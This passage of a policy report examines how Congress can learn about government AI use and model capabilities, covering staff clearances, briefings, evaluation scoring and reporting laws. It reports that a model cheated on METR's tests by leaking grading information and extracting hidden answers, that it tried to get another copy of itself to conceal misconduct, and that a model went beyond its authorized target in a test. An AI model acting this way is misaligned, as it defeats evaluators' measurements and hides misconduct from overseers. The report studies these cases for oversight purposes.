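An individual member could reveal a secret without waiting for a committee. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" about what they say in either chamber. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court held a year later that the clause protected Gravel and the aide who helped him with the hearing, but not their arrangements to have the papers published privately.

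A senator who read a model's test score aloud on the Senate floor would therefore be safe from prosecution, but might not be if they gave the same score to a reporter. The Senate could still discipline the senator for the floor speech, since the clause only prevents questioning outside Congress. The agencies might also become more cautious about what they tell the committee, which could harm other members more than the senator who spoke. The clause gives no right to receive information, so it doesn't help a member whom the NSA or a committee chair has already refused.

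### Clearances for aides

An aide who helps a member with a technical report on a model may need more than a Top Secret clearance. Many NSA documents contain Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which covers intelligence sources, methods and analysis. Approval for both is called TS/SCI. The House and Senate treat members' personal aides differently.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared aides in a personal office | Two | Two, with a third for senators on certain committees |
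| Exceptions | None in the general rule | Party leaders can waive the limit |
| Access to SCI in a personal office | None | One aide |
| Who requests the clearance | The representative | The senator |
| Who decides which committee posts need one | The committee chair | The committee chair |

The Senate also allows each office one cleared fellow or official on loan from the executive branch and one cleared computer administrator. A loaned official could conveniently provide AI expertise, but this would be awkward if the official's home agency had written the report.

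Until 2021, senators' personal aides could not have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Senator Chris Murphy, who campaigned to change this, counted about 280 Senate staff with SCI access in early 2020, but only 37 senators could turn to one of them, Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push* reported. In November 2021, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that each senator could have one personal aide with a Top Secret/SCI clearance, on top of the existing allocations, according to The Hill's *Senators’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021).

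The House has not followed. AGI's *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026) confirms that representatives' personal aides still cannot get SCI access through their jobs. An aide who already holds TS/SCI as a military reservist cannot use it for congressional work. AGI, an advocacy group whose initials do not stand for artificial general intelligence, wants the House to let each representative nominate one aide for SCI access. A separate proposal in the current Congress would exclude certain aides with military clearances from the limit of two cleared aides.

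The House rules make it especially hard for offices to share scarce specialists. An aide who works partly for a committee and partly for a representative counts as personal staff, and so cannot have access to SCI. If two offices pooled their money to hire someone who understood AI evaluation, that person could not read most of the NSA's reports. A member of the House Armed Services Committee can designate a personal aide with a Top Secret clearance to read the committee's classified material, but that access does not include SCI.

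Committee aides have better access, but those on the Senate Intelligence Committee need a clearance and must agree under oath to follow the Senate's rules. The committee and its staff directors then decide what each aide needs to know. Senators can also assign a personal aide to help with a committee's work, but under the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, the committee may admit only one such aide per senator at a time and may require a clearance.

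### Who grants a clearance and who can revoke it

Members and committee chairs choose which of their aides should have clearances, and the House and Senate security offices process the requests. An executive agency grants and pays for the clearance, as the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, explains in *Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs*. The agency can also delay or refuse a clearance, so the executive branch could exclude the aide a senator relies on to understand a briefing.

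Congress can also revoke clearances. The House Sergeant at Arms and the Office of Senate Security investigate suspected violations by employees, and penalties range from a reprimand to loss of clearance and dismissal. In the House, the aide's employer normally imposes the penalty. The Senate's security office can recommend a penalty to the employer or refer the case to the Ethics Committee. If the office considers the violation intentional, it may also refer the case to the Justice Department.

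The two branches also disagree about who decides what a cleared aide needs to know. Congress's rules leave this to the relevant congressional office, while the executive branch leaves it to the agency that produced the information, according to POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*. A committee that already had a test report from the NSA could hand it to its aide, but if the report were still at the NSA, the agency's view would prevail in practice.

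AGI found that congressional staff can wait a year or more for a clearance, and the House does not give them interim clearances. A dozen 30-day model tests could therefore finish before a newly hired AI specialist is cleared to read about any of them. The House Sergeant at Arms once reported on waiting times but restricted the report's circulation, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether agencies treat some offices worse than others.

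Better executive branch data on clearance times would also help. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in December 2025 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not given agencies adequate guidance for checking this data. The Senate Intelligence Committee agreed and told the Director to fix the problem promptly.

### Congress's support agencies

A committee without enough cleared specialists could turn to the agencies that work for Congress. The GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office all have some posts that require clearances. But a clearance does not entitle their analysts, or committee aides, to see a particular program.

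The GAO has the most legal power of the three. It has a general right to agency records, but it cannot subpoena or sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so its auditors need the NSA's cooperation to review much of the agency's work. Agencies are more likely to cooperate when an intelligence committee has asked for the audit. In its August 2026 report, the Senate committee directed the GAO to audit the intelligence agencies' support for vetting Chinese applicants for student and research visas, with a first briefing due in 180 days.

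The committee could order a similar audit of AI testing. A six-month audit would be too slow for any one model, but auditors could examine several past tests and find out whether the NSA had applied its threshold consistently. A committee could not learn that by reading one report at a time.

The Congressional Research Service is less suited to handling classified information because it works for every member and committee, and its analysts are most useful when they can share their work widely. It could still help a member prepare for a classified briefing on a model, for instance by explaining how the developer's published tests worked and which questions they left unanswered.

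The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates what bills will cost. For the 2027 intelligence bill, the Senate committee asked the office to cover only the unclassified provisions and said it was impractical to estimate the cost of the secret operations. If the classified annex paid for a large new AI program, the committee's public report would give senators no independent estimate of its cost when they decided how to vote.

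### Whether more aides should have clearances

Supporters of wider clearance argue that members cannot oversee programs that none of their own staff can read about. Issue One, a political reform group, said that the amount of TS/SCI information tripled between 2007 and 2017. AGI argues that the House could match the Senate at little cost because Top Secret and TS/SCI clearances require the same background investigation. POGO noted that the Congressional Budget Office had found that an earlier Senate proposal would have "no budgetary impact." The Senate's change had broad bipartisan support, according to First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021).

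The main objection to clearing more aides is that each one could leak secrets or attract a foreign intelligence service. Both chambers have an official policy of limiting clearances to "the absolute minimum required" for business. Clearing one aide for every representative would give more than 400 new people potential access to SCI, over four times the number the Senate allowed in 2021. Personal aides also tend to cover many subjects and change jobs often, so an aide might leave soon after receiving a clearance.

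Physical controls reduce this risk. The Senate bars its personal offices from storing Top Secret material, and staff may not discuss anything above Secret there. In the House, such material must stay in certified secure rooms. Aides would read reports about a model under supervision and could not keep them at their desks. These rules cannot stop aides from repeating what they remember, but the same is true of members. AGI accepts that the new aides would need counterintelligence training.

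The case for allowing each representative one aide with a TS/SCI clearance is good, but the change would help AI oversight only to a limited extent. The aide would still have to show a need to know, and the Pentagon would still exclude personal staff from its special access programs. Another cleared aide would not have helped Senator Rockefeller in 2003, because the terms of his briefing barred him from consulting any staff.

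Committees would probably gain more from a few technical specialists of their own than from personal aides. A specialist who had read several NSA test reports could notice that the testers had allowed fewer attempts than before, or had stopped giving models certain tools. A personal aide who saw one report a year would have little to compare it with. Since a clearance can take more than a year, a committee would have to hire specialists well before it knew which model they should examine.

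## What a briefing can show about a model's capabilities

Even with a cleared specialist beside her, a senator can leave a briefing with a mistaken idea of what a model can do. In Case A, the finding that an unreleased commercial model can break into well-defended networks would depend on how the NSA's testers set up and scored the test, and on how someone summarized the results for the committee.

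### From the test to the summary

The meaning of a test result depends on the tasks the model was given. If the testers used practice networks with flaws that software makers fixed years ago, a break-in would be little evidence that the model could get into the Treasury's network. Copies of real government networks would make a better test, though the results would be more sensitive.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over 50 attempts, its chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The NSA could accurately report either figure. The 92% figure describes the danger from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but the 5% figure applies if a single failure would set off an alarm.

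Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes a task to a model and carries out the model's moves. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same day. Both came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

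With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

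| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores therefore differ in effort as well as in harness. At maximum effort, changing only the harness raised Astra's score by about 36 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

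ARC Prize defends both scores because they measure different things. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with its developer's own features. A committee would need the Standard score to judge whether Astra was better than a rival. The Provider Adapter score would be a closer guide to what an agency or a capable adversary could get out of Astra. The committee would learn little about hacking from either score because, as ARC Prize cautions, the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

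The safeguard setting can change a result too. For the Astra launch, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. OpenAI did not say whether Astra was also tested without them, and a committee would want to know. In Case A, the NSA would ideally report results with the safeguards on, to show what an ordinary customer could do, and with them off, to show what someone who had stolen the model could do.

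### How to count cheating

The choice of scoring rule had an even larger effect when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing this with how long the model itself can run. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

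METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts in which Sol cheated as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

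METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend in AI, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. That may well be right, but if an official passed on only the conclusion, a committee would not know that the main measurement had failed or that some of the remaining evidence came from the developer.

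The NSA would find cheating even harder to score. METR can treat an attack on the test software as a failure because it is testing whether the model can do the assigned programming. But in a hacking test, a model that breaks into the grading system has shown some of the skill the test is meant to measure. The NSA could reasonably count this as a success, a failure or a separate finding. The committee would need to know which it chose, especially if the model came close to the threshold for a covered frontier model.

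Even careful measurements can mislead when they are summarized. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score at the top without naming the harness. Many news reports then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet had made the same comparison.

When both models used the Standard harness, they scored 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement. Sol would presumably also have done better with OpenAI's features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled Sol's scores. An official comparing two models for a committee could easily make the same mistake without meaning to mislead.

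### Oral briefings

An oral briefing is the quickest way to tell Congress about a test, and members can question the official giving it on the spot. It can establish that a test took place and what the official thinks of the result. It conveys the test's conditions poorly, because listeners have to know which conditions to ask about and remember the answers.

Some briefings cover AI in general rather than a particular model. In July 2023 the Director of National Intelligence, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and other senior officials gave senators a classified briefing on AI. GovCon Wire's *White House, DOD, IC Officials to Brief Senators on Artificial Intelligence* quoted Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, calling it the first such briefing for all senators. He wanted them to learn how the government was adopting AI for national security and what adversaries were doing with it. That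 would be useful background for writing laws, but it would not give a senator enough information to judge a particular model.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered the companies' new models with advanced cyber capabilities, the risks to critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. At the time, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages.

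The timing was good, because the aides heard about these models while access was still restricted. OpenAI said it had briefed several other House and Senate committees the same week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff. But the companies were describing their own products. Both were still arranging access with federal agencies, and the committee would need to hear from those agencies about any tests they ran.

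### Live demonstrations

A live demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something at least once. On 13 May, Anthropic showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee how Mythos finds and reasons through software flaws. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* reports that a committee aide called it one of the first live demonstrations for Congress and said it reinforced how urgent it is to get such models to the government's civilian cyber defenders.

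A company chooses what to demonstrate and can rehearse it. Members who watch a model find one security flaw do not learn how often the model fails, how it compares with older models, or whether it could use the flaw to break into a system. They also learn less about a model's weaknesses than about its strengths, because a failure might only mean that the presenter set the task up badly.

The committee had seen another kind of demonstration at a briefing in April, when presenters showed members how people could use jailbroken models to help carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Republican, told reporters that what he had seen "with just a short amount of time typing in questions, is very scary". The briefing was good evidence that people can get around safeguards. To judge how much the models added to the danger, members would also need to know what an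 attacker could find without them.

Several of the people who most needed to see Mythos missed the demonstration in May. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that they included Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, and Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Ogles was planning a hearing on the model. Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's top Democrat, was also absent and expected her staff to summarize the session for her.

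Committee Democrats also requested a classified briefing from Anthropic. Closing a session to the press and the public does not by itself allow anyone to discuss classified information there. Members at the May session asked whether the government was using Mythos and where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency stood. Anthropic could probably describe its customers in general terms at that session, but discussing flaws Mythos had found in classified networks would have required a classified one.

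### Written evaluations and hands-on access

A written evaluation can preserve details that a listener would miss. METR's post on Sol is only a few pages long, but it defines cheating, gives results under three scoring rules, with confidence intervals for two of them, and lists what OpenAI provided. The list includes a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and access to its unedited reasoning.

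The reader of an evaluation still has to trust whoever wrote it. METR did its evaluation under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post about it. METR said the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A committee reading an NSA evaluation should ask whether the developer reviewed it and what the developer asked the NSA to remove.

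Tests of this kind cannot settle every question. METR saw Sol reason about being tested, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal misconduct. METR found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behavior, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, and that testers could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

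With hands-on access, a committee could check some claims for itself. A specialist could repeat a task from the NSA's report, change the wording, and see whether the result held up. This would be most useful for showing that a model can do something officials have said it cannot.

A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence. Someone who tried Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness at low effort would see a score of 17.5% and might conclude that it was bad at unfamiliar games. A committee aide with an ordinary account and only an afternoon for testing could underestimate a model in the same way. The aide's version might also have safeguards that the NSA had removed from its own. For permanent access, Congress would need people who could set up proper tests as well as accounts.

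A committee would learn most about a result like the one in Case A by reading a written evaluation that describes its methods and then questioning the testers.

### Senator Warner's remark about Mythos

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said publicly that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source, according to an Associated Press story carried by NDTV.

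Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. He spoke at an open hearing, listed as the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), where the four witnesses came from a trade association and three research organizations. No NSA witness was there to confirm or qualify what he said.

*The Economist* quoted the remark. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* recounts how social media users soon turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. The test was an internal exercise with no outside intruder. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. His guess was sensible, but the NSA has not said what it found.

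On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests through Project Glasswing, the company's initiative for securing critical software. According to the official, Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

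The two accounts may be compatible. Mythos could have found the flaws within hours and broken in later, with or without human help, and Warner could have described the two stages as one. Or Rudd may have used "broke into" loosely. The official said only that finding the flaws quickly did not prove Mythos could exploit them as quickly, which leaves open the possibility that it did exploit them. An official might also want to avoid suggesting that most classified systems were easy to enter, while Warner had a reason to use the most striking version of the story.

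Other retellings changed the claim in different ways. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* took "our classified systems" to mean the NSA's own. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reported that the model had identified vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems. That claim combines Warner's "almost all" with the official's more cautious verb, and neither of them had made it.

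TechRadar also called the model Mythos Preview, while the official had referred only to Mythos. Government Executive reported that Warner had said by mid-May that Rudd had briefed him and Chairman Tom Cotton on Mythos. If Warner was recalling that briefing in June, he was probably describing a version earlier than Mythos 5, one of the company's latest models at the time of the hearing.

### What a written report would have settled

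A short written report could have resolved most of this. It would have identified the version of Mythos and replaced "almost all" with a count out of the total number of systems tested. It would also have stated whether the testers used live systems or copies, and whether Mythos started outside the network or with an employee's account. Starting with an account would make a break-in much easier.

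For each system, the testers could have recorded how far Mythos got, how long each stage took, and what help people gave. The first stage is finding a flaw. The model or a person must then write code that exploits the flaw, use it to get into the system, and reach the classified files. With that record, a reader could have told whether Warner's "broke into" or the official's "identified" was the better description.

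The difference affects what Congress should do. If Mythos had only found flaws, the agencies would need money and staff to fix them. If it had reached classified files within hours, the committees would also need to ask whether a foreign intelligence service with a similar model had already done the same, and whether the agencies would have noticed.

The report would also have needed to compare Mythos with other models. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the government to object to a directive restricting access to the Mythos models. They said the models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks," and many of them regularly used other models for similar work. If an older or freely available model could have found the same flaws, restricting Mythos would have done little to protect the systems.

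The NSA could have given the intelligence committees all this without describing any flaws. It would have a stronger case for withholding the figures from the public, because the number of vulnerable systems could help an attacker until the agencies had fixed them. But after Warner spoke, the public already had the most alarming version, and a brief unclassified correction from the NSA would have been more useful than an anonymous one.

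Questions that a committee asks after a briefing may be harder to answer. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Without the model, the NSA could not repeat the test if a committee asked for a different scoring rule or a missing comparison. It could only consult its records, so the committees would depend on how thorough those records were.

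Sen. Mark Warner was still seeking more information in August, when he and four other Democrats pressed the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A briefing from the head of the NSA had evidently not explained those standards.

In November an internal NSA system for sharing classified information went down for a time. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said institutions including the NSA were patching systems where they had found vulnerabilities, as WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* reported. He did not link this to the Mythos test. A committee with a list of the systems in that test could have asked whether the agencies had fixed them.

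### Developers as a second source

Congress can also ask the company that made a model. In March 2026, Sen. Mark Warner and five colleagues wrote to six AI companies about their work with the Pentagon, asking what rules governed its access to their technology and what controls existed in case it misused that technology (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026). A company can answer such questions from its own contracts, unless those contracts forbid it.

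The developer of a commercial model is often the best-informed source about it. It knows how it trained the model, which safeguards it added, and how the model behaved in its own tests. It may also know about failures no outside tester would see, such as the internal incidents OpenAI shared with METR. A committee could ask for the same incident reports before an NSA briefing and use them to prepare its questions.

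Developers can also correct testers. OpenAI noticed that Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores were surprisingly low and traced the problem to two settings. The company had an obvious interest in a higher score, but others could check its explanation, and ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. If the NSA told a committee that a model had fallen below its threshold, the developer might be able to explain that the testers had set the model up badly. It would have less reason to point out the error if a higher score meant restrictions on its product.

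The developer may know much less once an agency has adapted the model. In Case B, the agency might have trained the model further on intercepted messages, written secret instructions for ranking them, and connected it to databases the developer has never seen. The developer could tell the committee which version it had supplied, but probably not how often the agency's system missed an important message.

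An agency could change a model's abilities considerably without changing the model itself. ARC Prize raised Astra's score by about 36 points by changing only the harness. When it also let Astra write and run code in a more advanced setup, Astra built its own maps, planners and search programs for each game. An agency that let a model use the agency's own hacking tools might get results the developer had never seen. A clumsy harness could also make the agency's system worse than the commercial product, and the developer would not know that either.

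A committee could ask the company and the agency matching questions. The company can say which version it delivered, when, and with which safeguards. The agency can explain what it changed and give the results of tests on the system its staff use. If the agency has tested only the version the company delivered, the committee will know that nobody has tested the one in use.

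## Reporting duties on government AI use already in law

A committee that questions a developer or an agency has to know what to ask, but several laws require officials to report without being asked, either on AI itself or on operations in which they may have used it. Such a report could cover a policy, a use or a capability. A policy is a rule about AI, such as a requirement to test every model before buying it. A use is a task that an agency gives a model, such as ranking intercepted messages. A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, such as how many practice networks it can break into in 50 attempts. Almost all the existing duties concern policies and uses, so an official could comply with every one of them and still not tell Congress how capable a model is.

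### Civilian agencies' public inventories

Civilian agencies must publish use-case inventories, which list what they use AI for. This duty comes from Trump's 2020 executive order, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies must update their inventories every year, with limited exceptions. They must also report on certain widely used commercial AI products and on any waivers they granted under the 2025 memorandum.

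Agencies share the inventories with one another and with the public, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* from the CIO Council, a group of senior federal technology officials. Any member of Congress can read them without a committee seat or a secure room.

The inventories leave out national security systems, which federal law defines as systems that agencies use for intelligence, code-breaking, military command, weapons and similar missions, or that hold classified information. Because the exemption depends on the system in which a model is used, the Treasury would have to list a commercial model it uses to summarize public comments, but the NSA would not have to list the same model if it ran it on intercepts. Legislators can therefore learn a good deal from the inventories about the government's routine AI use, but almost nothing about intelligence agencies'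 secret uses.

### The intelligence community's policies and registry

For intelligence agencies, the main AI provision is section 3334m of title 50 of the U.S. Code. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on how these agencies acquire and use AI, and to review those policies every year. The policies must include minimum guidelines for evaluating models, covering when to retrain or retire a model, what documents an auditor should receive, and when to test a model's resistance to attack. The section does not require an inventory, nor does it require the Director to send Congress the policies or any evaluation results.

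Congress expanded the section in December 2025 through the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2026, part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The Director must now apply the policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host on classified networks. The intelligence community's Chief AI Officer, or another official the Director chooses, must set testing standards proportionate to risk, including benchmarks for performance and safety. Each agency head must track how well the agency's AI performs.

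Agencies that follow these rules will produce much of the information about capabilities that a committee would need, but none of the act's four AI sections requires a report to Congress. Their other provisions include NSA guidance on protecting AI from theft and a ban on using the Chinese app DeepSeek on intelligence systems.

In the same part of the act, Congress set stricter reporting duties for biotechnology and wrote no similar ones for AI. The NSA, the CIA and four other intelligence bodies must each notify Congress within 15 days of choosing a senior official for biotechnology. The Director must also report every year for three years on how the agencies share intelligence about biotechnology.

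The executive branch keeps some central records. In January 2025 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed a directive telling the Chief AI Officer to designate a registry in which intelligence agencies would document each of their AI models (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Agencies must also keep an inventory of AI uses that fall under a restriction and give it to the Chief AI Officer on request. An agency that waives a minimum safeguard must normally tell the Chief AI Officer within three days.

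A committee that wants to know which models the agencies run would do well to start with the registry. Other intelligence agencies can search it, except for entries exempt from normal sharing, which may go in separate registries. Congress has no standing right to see it, but the intelligence committees could request it under section 3092. The registry is unlikely to be complete, because Haines exempted tests of products that an agency is considering buying, as long as the agency does not use them in its operations.

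### The rescinded 2024 memorandum

Haines took many of her restrictions from National Security Memorandum-25, which is no longer in force. President Biden issued the memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 October 2024. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, a framework released with it banned some uses of AI in national security, identified high-impact uses that needed closer scrutiny, and set minimum safeguards.

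Biden also told the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, to seek voluntary tests of the capabilities of at least two frontier models before their public release. Agencies were to plan classified tests of whether advanced models could help people create chemical or biological threats, according to RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024).

Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which would include the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and criticized its "ideological mandates". EPIC, a privacy group, objected that Trump had not replaced the framework with a comparable one.

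The status of Haines's directive is less clear. It rests partly on section 3334m, which a president cannot repeal, so the Director still needs AI policies of some kind. But Haines also wrote it partly to carry out Biden's memorandum, and an official could call it associated guidance. Even if the directive is still in force, its inventory covers only restricted uses, and the main restrictions were in the framework. Unless the Chief AI Officer has since added restrictions, an agency might now be able to comply with a nearly empty list.

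In a memorandum, Trump ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September, with "implementation and reporting requirements". He wanted it to match the civilian rules as far as appropriate, so it could include an inventory. He did not specify who would receive the reports, but the recipients he named elsewhere in the memorandum were executive officials. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A congressional committee could use those methods to judge whether a test score was meaningful, but Trump did not require anyone to send them to Congress.

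### Autonomous weapons

Congress has asked for more information about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

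The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) identifies three duties to report to the defense committees. The Secretary of Defense must notify them of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the change. He must report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Since December 2025, he must also notify them of each waiver.

A waiver notice is due within 30 days after the waiver. It must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last, according to the text of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The notice must be unclassified, but the Secretary can add a classified annex. Congress also added legal reviews to what the annual report must cover.

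The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. These reports would therefore not cover a model that breaks into foreign networks by itself. They would probably also omit a model that drafts a target list for an officer to approve, because the software is not a weapon and a person still makes the choice.

The Pentagon can also reduce the number of reports by changing its own policy. Trump ordered the Secretary to update the directive by 3 September 2026. If the update removed the senior review for a whole class of weapons, the defense committees would receive one notice of the change and then no waiver notices for those weapons, because there would be no review to waive.

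Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked about the update in advance in a 12 June letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing. His six questions included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and he set a deadline of 26 June, according to Senator Gallego's office (2026). The law did not require Hegseth to meet that deadline, and it requires notice only after a change. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

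### Military and cyber operations

Three sections of title 10 require the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees in writing about military operations or cyber weapons. None was written specifically for AI.

Section 130f covers sensitive military operations, including lethal or capture operations against specific people outside a declared theater of active armed conflict. The notice is due within 48 hours after the operation.

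Section 395 sets the same deadline for reporting sensitive military cyber operations. To qualify, an operation must aim to cause an effect in cyberspace against a foreign country or terrorist group with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. It must also carry a medium or high risk of consequences such as collateral damage, political retaliation or unintended detection. The Pentagon estimates these risks. If an operation uses a model whose behavior is hard to predict, the estimate might be wrong, and the committees would not hear about an operation wrongly rated low risk.

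Under section 396, the committees receive notice within 48 hours after the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon. Every quarter they also receive the combined results of legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons. Sections 395 and 396 exempt covert actions, which have their own reporting rules, and training exercises to which all the affected countries have consented.

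| Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Form and main exemptions | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency uses AI | OMB and the public | Every year | Public; exempts national security systems | Use |
| Director sets intelligence AI policies | No one in Congress | None | No report required | Policy |
| Intelligence agency has a restricted AI use | Chief AI Officer | On request | Internal; exempts trials before a purchase | Use |
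| Pentagon changes Directive 3000.09 | Defense committees | 30 days | Must explain the change | Policy |
| Pentagon issues a waiver under the directive | Defense committees | 30 days | Unclassified, with optional classified annex; exempts cyber capabilities | Use |
| Pentagon approves or deploys lethal autonomous weapons | Defense committees | Every year until the end of 2029 | Exempts cyber capabilities | Use |
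| Military conducts a sensitive operation | Defense committees | 48 hours | Written, usually classified; exempts most operations in declared war zones | Use |
| Military conducts a sensitive cyber operation | Defense committees | 48 hours | Written, usually classified; exempts covert action | Use |
| Military uses a cyber weapon | Defense committees | 48 hours | Written, usually classified; exempts covert action | Use |
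| Military lawyers review a cyber weapon | Defense committees | Every quarter | Combined results; exempts covert action | Capability, but only its legality |

The quarterly notice comes closest to a report on capability, but it covers whether a weapon is lawful, not how well it works. Because the results are combined, the committees may also not be able to tell which capability the lawyers reviewed.

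### Cases A, B and D

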